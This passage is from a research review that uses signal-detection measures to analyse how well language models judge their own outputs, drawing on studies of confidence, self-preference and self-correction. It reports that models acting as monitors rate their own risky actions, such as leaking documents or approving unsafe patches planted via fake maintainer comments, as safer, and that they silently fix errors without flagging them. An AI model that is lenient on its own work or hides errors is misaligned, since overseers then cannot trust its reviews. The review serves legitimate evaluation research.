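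The comparison of the two Llama models uses the same quantity. At T = 1.0 on TriviaQA, the instruction-tuned model had a d_a of 1.39 and a c of −2.40, and the base model had a d_a of 1.45 and a c of −1.92. Cacioli infers that instruction tuning mainly changes the response policy and leaves the ability to discriminate nearly intact. The claim about sensitivity is plausible, although the AUROCs in the table (.773 and .836) are further apart than one would expect from the d_a values. The claim about policy is weaker, because instruction tuning may just raise a model's word probabilities in general, which would lower c without changing what the model would accept on review. Testing that would require asking both models for verdicts on their answers.

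A developer can still use log-probabilities to filter answers. The developer then chooses the cut-off, and with it the criterion.

### A scorer that penalised long answers

In July 2026, Cacioli revised the companion study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, after finding a fault in the automatic scorer. The scorer required an exact or near match with the answer key, so it often marked an answer wrong when a model put the right name inside a longer sentence. Some models are wordier than others, and of the answers that people judged correct, the scorer had missed 53% from one model and 26% from another.

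The repaired scorer also accepts an answer if it contains any version of the correct name as consecutive words. This raised agreement with human labels from .76 to .86. The companion study uses the March study's data and adds a fourth model, Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The table gives its TriviaQA results at T = 1.0.

| Model | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, corrected | AUROC, old labels | AUROC, corrected |
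|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 42.8% | 47.8% | .839 | .847 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | .831 | .833 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | .855 | .792 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | .747 | .760 |

On the corrected labels, Mistral fell from first to third in AUROC. The old labels had also shown that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. This perfect inverse ranking weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions after the correction, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

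Random labelling errors would have lowered Mistral's AUROC, but these errors raised it. The answers relabelled from "wrong" to "correct" must therefore have had fairly low confidence scores. While they were marked wrong, Mistral seemed to be giving its errors low confidence, but many of those answers were correct and embedded in long sentences. The March study also found a high rate of missed matches, but Cacioli argued there that they affected all conditions alike, making the sensitivity estimates conservative and leaving the ordering unchanged. For Mistral, the missed matches made the estimate too high and its place in the ordering unreliable.

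The correction mainly overturns the March comparison between models, which presented Mistral (d_a = 1.97) as a better discriminator than Llama 3 8B Instruct (1.39), with a more lenient criterion. With the corrected labels, Mistral is the worse discriminator, at 1.12 against 1.35. Its March figure was suspect even before the correction, because a d_a of 1.97 implies an AUROC of .92 under the normal model and the measured AUROC was .71. Cacioli had warned that sparse bins inflated d_a for Mistral. In the July results, the AUROC implied by d_a is within .01 of the measured AUROC for all four models.

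The March findings about the spread of the evidence are in doubt for a different reason. The z-ROC slope was below 1 in every condition, which would mean that the evidence always varies more among correct answers than among incorrect ones. For the base Llama model on TriviaQA, the slope was .78 in March but 1.18 in the July study. It was also 1.18 on the old labels, so the scorer did not cause the difference. Mistral's AUROC on the old labels also differs between the studies, at .713 in March and .855 in July. These changes may be due to the July study's use of eight bins, each with an equal share of the answers at T = 1.0, although the March study reports that AUROC hardly depended on the kind of bin.

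The contrast between the models' own errors and random errors is more reliable. Judging by the change in accuracy, about 9% of the supposed errors for the two Llama models and 23% for Mistral were actually correct answers. Removing them might raise sensitivity to the models' own errors somewhat, but they are too few to explain a gap between zero and 1.7.

The corrected labels still contain errors. When people checked a further sample, 18.4% of the answers that the new scorer rejected were correct, and the rate still varied between models. Small differences in the ranking therefore mean little, but the difference between the best and worst models is large enough to matter in use. If a developer kept only the half of the answers with the highest log-probabilities, accuracy would rise from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base Llama model, but only from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. For all four models, confidence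 was least informative on questions about science and technology.

### Temperature in the two studies

The studies' findings on temperature also differ. The companion study measures how informative confidence is by the share of the uncertainty about correctness that it removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). At T = 1.0, this share was between .15 and .30 for the four models. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1.0, it varied by only .009 for Mistral, .016 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and .027 for Gemma, while accuracy fell. Only the base Llama model changed much, by .103, and its confidence became more informative at higher temperatures.

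Mistral had the largest rise in AUROC on TriviaQA in March but the smallest change in July. The range of temperatures was narrower in July, but in March Mistral's AUROC rose from .664 to .713 between T = 0.5 and T = 1.0 alone. The bins may again explain the difference. At low temperatures, most of Mistral's answers would have fallen in the top few equal-width bins, and answers in the same bin count as ties, which pull AUROC towards .5. A higher temperature would spread the answers over more bins and raise the AUROC even if the underlying ranking were no better. The July result is more credible because it uses better labels and its estimates are consistent with each other. It suggests that moderate changes in temperature have little effect on the sensitivity of most models' confidence, though the base Llama model is an exception.

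Changing the temperature during generation also changes the answers, so it is a poor way to make a self-grading model stricter. The alternative is to keep the answer and rescale the probability of the verdict. Kadavath and colleagues did something similar with a model trained on human feedback, whose probabilities were too extreme. Recalculating them at T = 2.5 largely corrected their calibration on three tests. Applied to a true/false verdict, this would turn a probability of .99 into .86. It would not change .5 or the ranking of the answers, so AUROC and the verdicts at a cut-off of .5 would stay the same. Only verdicts at other cut-offs, such as .9, would become stricter or more lenient.

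### Meta-d' and the difficulty of the task

Comparisons of AUROC between tasks have a further problem, because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more easily when the task is easy. Suppose an observer decides which of two kinds of stimulus is present, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from the cut-off. If no information is lost between the decision and the confidence rating, the observer judges its own decisions as well as possible, but the AUROC of its confidence still rises from about .66 when the decision has a d' of 1 to about .90 when it has a d' of 3.

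Psychologists correct for this with meta-d', the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' of the decision gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the decision, and an M-ratio of .7 means that some of it was lost. The actual d' measures skill at the task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, not skill at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

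Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, argue for using these measures on language models. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three tasks with two possible answers: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply, at least 10,000 times per task.

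| Model and task | d' of the decision | M-ratio | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | .86 | .87 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | .83 | .77 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | .87 | .73 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | .69 | .80 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | .77 | .67 |

GPT-5's AUROC for judging its own answers was much higher on one task than on another, but its M-ratio hardly changed, so the difference came from the difficulty of the tasks. The last two rows show that AUROC and M-ratio can rank models in opposite orders. Every M-ratio in the study was below 1, ranging from about .65 to .90, so all three models lost some of the information they had used in their decisions when they rated their confidence.

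A developer who needs to catch errors on one particular task should still look at AUROC. On a hard task, a model with a high M-ratio makes good use of weak evidence but will still miss many of its errors. The M-ratio is more useful for finding out whether a model's self-assessment has room to improve. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that even in people, the M-ratio is not perfectly independent of task difficulty or response bias.

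Open-ended questions don't fit the method. A model that writes "Canberra" has not chosen between two kinds of stimulus, so there is no d' for the decision. An earlier version of Cacioli's companion study instead treated correctness as the stimulus and the level of confidence as the response. But d' and meta-d' then both come from the same table of correctness by confidence, so their ratio stays close to 1 however good the confidence is. The remaining variation comes from unequal spreads. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios ranked the models and conditions almost exactly as the z-ROC slopes did, with a rank correlation of .95. Cacioli dropped the measure for this reason. Servajean and Servajean accept that relabelling answers as correct or incorrect may break the method's assumptions, and recommend it only where it applies.

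### Rating scales

The same objection applies to Dai and Wang, who use meta-d' and the M-ratio to conclude that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than one from 0 to 100. Their questions include four-option multiple choice and open mathematics problems. They calculate d' and meta-d' from H and F by the same formula, with the cut-off at the model's own decision criterion for d' and at .9 or .95 of the way up the scale for meta-d'. Both are therefore values of d' at points on a single ROC curve. If the equal-spread model held, they would be equal and the M-ratio would be 1.

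Their meta-d' still validly measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones at one high cut-off. When the rating scale changed from 0–100 to 0–20, meta-d' rose from 1.84 to 1.92 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 1.34 for Qwen3 30B. The M-ratio rose for all seven models they compared on the two scales, and in follow-up tests on two of them the gain was the same at three temperatures.

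But the cut-off doesn't mean the same thing on every scale. A 0–100 scale has ten values above .9, a 0–20 scale has two (19 and 20), and a 0–10 scale has only the top value. Models give certain numbers more often than others, so a change of scale can move many answers across the cut-off. Llama 4 Maverick's most common rating on the 0–100 scale was 90, just short of the cut-off, which requires more than .9. Part of the apparent gain in sensitivity may therefore be a change of operating point on a curve whose slope is not 1. Comparing AUROCs across the scales would largely avoid this problem, though ties would still reduce the area somewhat on coarse scales.

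The problem is clearer where Dai and Wang raised the rating for "no confidence at all" from 0 to 60. The M-ratio for GPT-5.2 fell from .92 to .69, and it fell for every other model too. The models kept using numbers near the top instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. GPT-5.2's most common rating on the ordinary scale was 95, which is .95 of the way from 0 to 100 but only .875 of the way from 60 to 100. If a model kept giving 95, its rescaled rating would have dropped below the .9 cut-off without any change in its confidence.

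The ratings also show why a fixed numerical threshold can be lenient. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence in an answer at 100, the answer was correct only 79% of the time. A rule that approved every answer with a confidence of at least 95 would have approved all of the incorrect answers rated 100.

### A second question or the answer's own probability

Asking a model to check its answer requires another run of the model, but the probability of the answer is available without one. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. For each question, the software calculated the average log-probability of every option and took the option with the highest average as the model's answer, instead of having the model write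 one. It then prompted the same model to judge whether that answer was correct and recorded the probability of "true".

| Model | Test | AUROC, probability of "true" | AUROC, average log-probability | AUROC, summed log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | .886 | .555 | .753 |
| | TruthfulQA | .667 | .593 | .742 |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | .759 | .547 | .693 |
| | TruthfulQA | .608 | .590 | .659 |
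| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ARC-Challenge | .765 | .557 | .693 |
| | TruthfulQA | .548 | .611 | .634 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | ARC-Challenge | .463 | .511 | .533 |
| | TruthfulQA | .494 | .614 | .578 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | ARC-Challenge | .525 | .484 | .537 |
| | TruthfulQA | .363 | .562 | .503 |

The second question helped most for Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, where AUROC was .886, compared with .555 for the average log-probability of the same answers. The summed log-probability had an AUROC of .753, but Phalod scored that method on the answers it chose itself, which may differ from those chosen by the average. The gap between .886 and .753 may therefore reflect different answers as well as different sensitivity.

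The high figure may also overstate how well the model judges its own answers. Only 60% of the answers that the software picked for Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge were correct. The model may not have made some of these errors if it had simply been asked the question, and those errors would be easier for it to reject on review.

On TruthfulQA, the second question was less useful. It beat the average log-probability for Qwen2.5 7B and, slightly, for Phi-2, but the summed log-probability had a higher AUROC for every model. TinyLlama's AUROC of .363 is well below chance, so it tended to give wrong answers a higher probability of being true than right ones. The wording also mattered more on TruthfulQA, where presenting the check as an audit raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's AUROC from .548 to .620. On ARC-Challenge, the difference between the two wordings was at most .026 for every model.

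DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B is about the same size as Qwen2.5 7B but did no better than chance on either test. Phalod concludes that size alone does not determine how well a model checks itself. The scoring method may also have contributed to the poor result, because the model learned to reason at length before answering and the study took its verdict from the next token. Villuri and colleagues found that a verdict forced in this way can reflect a default choice that the model would have revised.

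For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, the second question separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the average log-probability did, but it was less well calibrated. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was .239, compared with .166 for the average log-probability. A developer using the second question would have to set the cut-off from labelled examples instead of treating its probabilities as the chance that an answer is right.

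With a well-placed cut-off, the two tests give very different results. If at most 10% of the approved answers may be wrong, a developer could approve 46% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers on ARC-Challenge using the second question, compared with 33% using the summed log-probability. On TruthfulQA, the second question would allow 0.3% and the summed log-probability 12%. Phalod suggests, but does not claim to have shown, that a model may detect weak reasoning on review but still accept a fluent but false answer.

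## Experiments that change who appears to have written the output

A judge may find its own errors harder to spot than other models' errors, so a high rate of wrong approvals on its own work doesn't prove that it is lenient toward that work. Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the text the same and changing only its apparent author. If the rating then changes, the difficulty of spotting errors in the text can't be the reason.

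### The same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code patches and other actions, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. They used three formats. In the baseline, the patch appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it within one response. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. The same-turn and previous-turn formats imply, but do not state, that the model wrote the patch.

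The experiment also varied who had really written the patch. Some patches came from the model that rated them, and others came from a different model but were inserted into the conversation as if the rater had written them. The results for code correctness were roughly as follows.

| Real author | Patch in a new user message | Patch in the judge's own turn |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Little or no leniency | Higher ratings |
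| Another model | Reference level | Usually little change |

The top left cell comes from Khullar and colleagues' reply to a reader of their online summary, who had asked whether models go easier on their own work. Models hardly did so without a cue from the conversation that the work was theirs. The cue also had little effect on ratings of other models' patches. Ratings rose mainly when the model had written the patch and the conversation presented it as the model's own. If the format alone had made models more generous, ratings of other models' patches would have risen too, so Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own output in some way.

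The pattern is less consistent outside code. An early version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. In a simulated office where an assistant could leak confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction. The computer-use results may overstate the effect, because the analysis omits cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, and those are probably the cases it would have judged most severely.

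The reported results for essays that the models had not written are inconsistent. According to the text, self-favouring shifts were more common, but in the accompanying ranking, where positive numbers indicate self-favouring, only three of the ten models have positive numbers. The sign is probably reversed in either the text or the ranking.

### Leniency and lost discrimination

Only the experiment on code correctness has objective labels. The models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that determined which patches were correct. The ratings separated correct from incorrect patches with an AUROC of .99 in the baseline, .89 in the same-turn format and .92 in the previous-turn format. Under the normal model, these are d_a values of about 3.3, 1.7 and 2.0 (this report's conversion), so sensitivity fell by 40% to 50%.

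Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, which brings the two groups' ratings closer together. Greater leniency alone would not lower AUROC, because a uniform rise in ratings leaves it unchanged.

The upper limit of the rating scale could produce a similar pattern, because a correct patch already rated 9 can gain only one point, while an incorrect patch rated 5 can gain two or more. But a ceiling lowers AUROC only by creating ties, and each tie lowers it half as much as a reversal. A ceiling alone would have to turn about a fifth of all correct-incorrect pairs into ties to lower AUROC from .99 to .89, as would happen if every correct patch and a fifth of the incorrect ones were rated 10. The published plot shows only each group's mean and a fitted contour, so it doesn't rule this out. Even then, the loss would be real for a developer,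 who sees only the ratings and couldn't separate the tied patches with any cut-off.

A numerical example shows how this combines with leniency. Suppose a developer sets a cut-off in the baseline at which the judge approves 95% of correct patches and 5% of incorrect ones, giving a d' of 3.3. Then suppose the same-turn format raises the evidence for incorrect patches until d' falls to 1.7, but doesn't change it for correct ones. At the old cut-off, the judge still approves 95% of correct patches but now also approves 46% of incorrect ones. The measured criterion falls from 0 to about −0.8, although the cut-off on the rating scale hasn't moved.

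Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the harmfulness of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Which model gave the ratings

The size of the fall in AUROC is less certain than the fall itself, because the paper describes the comparison in three ways.

| Where | What the .99 refers to | What changes between .99 and .89 |
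|---|---|---|
| First account in the text | A model's own patches in the baseline format | Only the presentation |
| Second account in the text | Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, rating patches it didn't write | The author of the patches, and perhaps their difficulty |
| Figure caption | Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code, where GPT-5's ratings of the same code are the comparison | The rater |

Only the first comparison isolates implied authorship. In the second, Claude's own errors might be harder for Claude to see. In the third, Claude might be a better judge of GPT-5's code than GPT-5 is, whoever appears to have written it. The online summary uses the second kind of comparison and gives .99 for other models' patches in the same-turn format. But according to the methods section, the study presents no same-turn results for patches by other authors.

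All the figures, including the several at .99, may be correct. If so, the other models' patches are a useful control, because they show that the format alone doesn't damage discrimination. The evidence for leniency is stronger because it doesn't depend on this one comparison. Khullar and colleagues calculated how much each model's ratings of every model's patches rose above baseline, and the largest rises were mostly in models' ratings of their own patches.

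The baseline AUROC of .99 is so close to the maximum that nearly any disturbance would lower it. It is also surprisingly high for ratings of real software patches. The reader who asked about leniency also noticed that most models gave GPT-5's patches lower baseline scores than those of GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, and wondered whether the problems were easy or the judges poor. Khullar and colleagues had kept only problems that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model failed to solve, so that incorrect patches would be plausible. This filter changes the mix of problems, so the .99 and the size of the drop may not apply to ordinary coding work.

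Sensitivity is much lower to begin with when the errors are subtler. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested two models on short Python programs that passed about three basic tests but failed a larger set of about a hundred. The judges read the programs without running them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro separated its own faulty programs from sound ones with an AUROC of .617, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored .639 on the same task with its own programs. On faulty programs by a much smaller model, they reached .894 and .786, respectively.

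When DeepSeek and MiMo judged each other's programs instead of their own, AUROC hardly changed. The outside judge did slightly worse than the author on the same programs, by .025 for DeepSeek's and .048 for MiMo's, but both confidence intervals included zero. The low scores therefore seem to reflect the difficulty of the errors rather than the judges' inability to see their own mistakes. They may even overstate how well the judges detect individual faults. Most of the faulty programs had no sound program for the same task to serve as a comparison, so a judge could score above chance just by recognising which tasks have weak tests.

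### A test set with only unsafe patches

Khullar and colleagues planted comments in software repositories, disguised as notes from a maintainer, requesting unsafe code such as an insecure way of running commands. They kept the patches in which the model had complied, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

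Every patch in this set is unsafe, so every approval is a false alarm, and the hit rate (the share of safe patches approved) can't be calculated. Suppose the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 50%. If approvals of safe patches also rose from 80% to 98%, d' would stay at 2.1 and the judge would only have become more lenient. If approvals of safe patches stayed at 80%, d' would fall from 2.1 to 0.8. The fivefold increase is a serious practical failure in either case, but the experiment would need safe patches from the same repositories to show whether the judge became more lenient or less able to tell safe patches from unsafe ones.

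The filter also limits each model to judging attacks that have already succeeded against it once. That is the right set for studying whether review catches such failures, but it can't be used to estimate how often unsafe patches get through overall.

### Telling the model who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also tested prompts that kept the patch in a user's message but attributed it to the model itself, attributed it to another model, or named no author. Each model's average ratings under these prompts were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, so they concluded that explicitly naming the author does not reliably produce the bias.

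Larger experiments on labels have found an effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The models then rated these sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Each set was labeled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false.

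The label "your own selection" raised the average rating by 0.43 points relative to a label naming another model, regardless of who had made the selection. Actual authorship had no detectable effect, as Chae and colleagues expected, because they had matched the selections on the judge's earlier unlabelled ratings. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the self label than under the other label. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges rated selections higher when they were labelled as their own and lower when they were labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed a reliable change only under the self label. GPT-5.5 gave lower ratings under the other label but showed no change under the self label, so a study that compared only the self label with no label would have found no bias in it.

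These results conflict less with the earlier study than they appear to. A rise of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, while half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the overall score rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale, which would fall within the variation Khullar and colleagues considered small. Stated authorship probably has a modest effect that takes many ratings to detect, and implied authorship can have a much larger one.

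In the second experiment, the self label raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility, so it doesn't make a model more generous on every criterion. Because neither task has right answers, the experiments can show that ratings shifted, but not whether the judges also became worse at telling good work from bad.

When a label names a real model, its effect on scores can reflect that model's reputation as well as the grader's bias toward its own work. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that text labelled as Claude's got higher scores and text labelled as Gemini's got lower ones, regardless of who wrote it. This makes Claude look biased toward itself and Gemini look biased against itself, though both models may be responding to the two names in the same way.

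Zhang tested whether telling a model who wrote a program changes how it grades programs with known faults, and found no self-protection. When the prompt attributed code to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model became relatively harsher on faulty programs it had actually written and relatively more lenient on faulty programs by MiMo. The difference between these two effects was statistically reliable, but the effect on its own programs was not reliable by itself. MiMo showed no detectable effect of either kind. DeepSeek may have responded to whether the claim was true, perhaps by recognizing a familiar style. Alternatively, the two sets of programs may have contained different kinds of faults, and the same claim may have affected the grading of each kind differently.

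A claim of authorship can also make a model change its answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models received an argument against an answer they had given. They changed their answers more often when the prompt attributed the argument to their own earlier session, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 points for the most affected model. Because the argument opposed the model's current answer, the effect looks more like a bias towards any text attributed to the model than a bias towards its latest output.

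### The self-correction blind spot

The experiments described so far asked models for a rating or a decision. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct an error without being asked. Suppose a user asks for 1 + 1. In one condition, the user's message also contains the wrong statement that the answer is 3. In the other, the same statement begins the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui recorded how often the model reached the right final answer.

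The self-correction blind spot is the proportional loss in accuracy when the error moves into the model's turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own apparent error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A distilled 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer to very simple questions 90.6% of the time when the user made the error and 46.2% when the error appeared as its own. Its blind spot, the proportional drop in accuracy, was 1 − .462/.906, or 49%. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they failed to correct.

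Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary instruction data contains almost no examples of a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, which contain many such corrections, cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Models trained to reason had a small or negative blind spot. These results are compatible with the finding that extra reasoning failed to help Claude Sonnet 4, because correcting a sum while working on it is a different task from rating the risk of a finished patch.

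Tsui tested only incorrect outputs, so the results can't separate sensitivity from response bias. A model would show a large blind spot if it tried to correct everything in the user's turn and nothing in its own, but also if it were worse at telling correct from incorrect statements in its own turn. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need to put correct statements in both positions and count how often the model wrongly "corrects" them. The same control is needed for "Wait", which might help the model find errors or might just make it more likely to abandon any answer.

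Inserted errors also differ from natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the errors they missed must be ones the model doesn't know are wrong. Cacioli found a similar contrast between a model's own wrong answers and random ones. The 64.5% therefore does not estimate how many natural mistakes a change of speaker would fix.

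### Detecting an error and reporting it

A later experiment shows that a model may recover from an error without mentioning it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, placed a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In the other conditions, they added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool output, or a system message labelled as memory. They counted how often the model explicitly said the claim was wrong.

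At least one of these changes produced a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, and the significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition was not the main cause. For Qwen2.5 72B on arithmetic, the rate was 16.7% with the audit request alone, 23.3% with a second copy inside the model's own reasoning, and 70.0% with the copy labelled as memory. Apparent authorship was not the only cause either, because a system message with a meaningless label produced a rate of only 30.0%.

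The accuracy of final answers hardly changed. Qwen got 76.7% right with the audit request alone and 80.0% with the memory label. Llama 3.3 70B never identified the false claim under the audit request, yet it got 70.0% of the answers right. The models often recomputed the correct result without commenting on the false claim. A self-grading system that relies on explicit verdicts would count this silence as approval of an error, even though the model could produce the right value.

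Chen and colleagues conclude that models can check their own reasoning but lack a practised way of treating it as something to reject. The results support this for the cases they tested, but each combination had only 30 tasks, all of which the model had failed to correct without an audit request. They also tested only false claims, so models becoming more ready to object to any claim, whether or not it is true, could explain part of the rise.

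### Reviewing in a new conversation

Two studies closer to ordinary practice found no clear benefit from moving the work to a new conversation, although this should help if implied authorship is the main problem. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 programs, documents and scripts, inserted five errors into each, and compared reviews in the original session with reviews in a new one.

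| | Original session | New session |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors found | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Comments per item | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Comments per item that matched no inserted error | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The original session was no more lenient than the new one. It made more comments and found about the same share of errors. The new session's comments were correct more often, but the combined scores did not differ significantly (p = .26). Song had reported a clear advantage for the new session in an earlier version, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run with unreliable records. A new session did perform better than a second review in the original session. However, Claude had not made the errors itself, and Khullar and colleagues found little bias toward inserted code.

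*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) used drafts that the models had written themselves. A program checked whether each proposed correction made the draft follow its instructions. Models that had written the draft accepted good corrections about as readily as a model seeing it for the first time, with a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). This result doesn't rule out a bias of up to about 13 points. A smaller effect would not be surprising here, because accepting a correction that meets a checkable requirement leaves less room for judgment than rating the risk of a patch.

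## Comparisons between a model's own answer and another's

Researchers also test for self-favouring by asking a model which of two unlabelled answers is better, its own or another's. They call a tendency to pick its own answer "self-preference". A model that writes better answers than the ones it is compared with should often pick its own, so a high rate of self-preference, like a high approval rate, does not prove bias.

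### Hits and false alarms in a choice between two answers

In this design, a hit means that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better, and a false alarm means that it picks its own answer when the other is better. H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate.

Suppose that the evidence for each answer follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that better answers average d' higher than worse ones. Let D be the evidence for the judge's own answer minus the evidence for the other. D has a mean of +d' when the judge's answer is better and −d' when the other is better. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent quantities add. If the judge picks its own answer whenever D exceeds a cut-off k, then

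z(H) = (d' − k)/√2

z(F) = (−d' − k)/√2

Subtracting and adding these equations, as for yes/no verdicts, gives

d' = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = k/√2

A judge with c = 0 picks whichever answer looks better to it. If c is negative, the judge favours its own answer, picking it even when the other looks somewhat better.

For example, a judge with H = .90 and F = .50 has z-scores of 1.28 and 0, so d' is 0.91 and c is −0.64. The same rates in a yes/no task would need a d' of 1.28, because the judge would have evidence about only one answer at a time. The cut-off k is −0.91, so the other answer must look better by 0.91 standard deviations before the judge picks it. This equals the average advantage of a better answer, so the judge picks the other answer only half the time when it is better. With the same sensitivity and no bias, the judge would pick the better answer in 74% of pairs,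 whoever wrote it.

The overall rate of self-preference is an average of H and F, weighted by how often the judge's own answer is better, so it depends on the quality of the rival. If this judge's answers are better in 80% of pairs, it picks its own in 82%. If they are better in only 20%, it picks its own in 58%. Subtracting the share of pairs in which its answer is better, as a rough measure of bias, gives 2 percentage points in the first case and 38 in the second, although H and F are the same in both.

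### Self-recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used summaries of news articles to study whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. Among the models they fine-tuned, those that were better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) objects that this evidence is correlational. A model may write in a style that it also rates highly. It would then recognise its own text by that style and prefer the text for the style, not for being its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the study of summaries also had no human verdicts to compare with the models'. Without some standard of quality, nobody can tell a hit from a false alarm.

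Wataoka and colleagues took human preferences as the standard and borrowed their measure of bias from research on fairness. A rule called equal opportunity requires a classifier to recognise deserving cases equally often in every group. Here the groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers, and an answer is deserving if people preferred it. The bias is the share of its own deserving answers that the judge picks, minus the share of other models' deserving answers that it picks:

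bias = H − (1 − F) = H + F − 1

Wataoka and colleagues' bias measure is zero exactly when c is zero, but its size also depends on sensitivity. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared two models' replies. Of the eight judges, GPT-4 had the largest bias, .52, while three of the weaker models had negative values, meaning they undervalued their own replies. GPT-4 picked its own reply in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where people preferred it, and in 160 of the 278 where people preferred the other. H is therefore .945 and F is .576. Wataoka and colleagues do not convert these rates to d' and c, but the conversion gives a d' of 1.0 and a c of −0.89. A judge with the same c and a d' of 3 would have a bias of only .11.

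GPT-4 was clearly biased toward its own replies, but the bias did not lower its accuracy on these pairs. People preferred GPT-4's reply in a proportion p = 87.6% of them, and at that base rate the criterion that minimises errors is ln[(1 − p)/p]/(√2 × d'), or about −1.4. GPT-4's bias was weaker than this. It agreed with people 88.0% of the time, and always picking its own reply would have scored 87.6%. The same bias would reduce accuracy far more if GPT-4 were compared with a stronger model.

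The labels are also debatable. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first noted that it couldn't see physical objects, GPT-3.5 simply gave a list, and the person preferred GPT-3.5's reply. Both replies were good. Because GPT-4 won so often, a few doubtful labels of this kind would distort F badly. If people had wrongly marked down 5% of the replies on which GPT-4 did better, those pairs would make up about 100 of the 278, and F on the other pairs would be about .36.

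Wataoka and colleagues attribute the bias to familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. A text has low perplexity when the model would have been likely to write it. When they grouped pairs of replies by the difference in perplexity, most judges favoured the more familiar reply, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. Among pairs with similar differences in perplexity, most judges picked their own replies about as often as other models' replies. So the judges may have favoured familiar text, whoever wrote it. However, they could not test GPT-4, the most biased judge, because its perplexities were not available.

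As with Witt and colleagues' line illusion, the verdicts can't show whether familiarity raises the evidence for a judge's own answers or whether the judge applies a more lenient rule to them.

### Tasks with known answers

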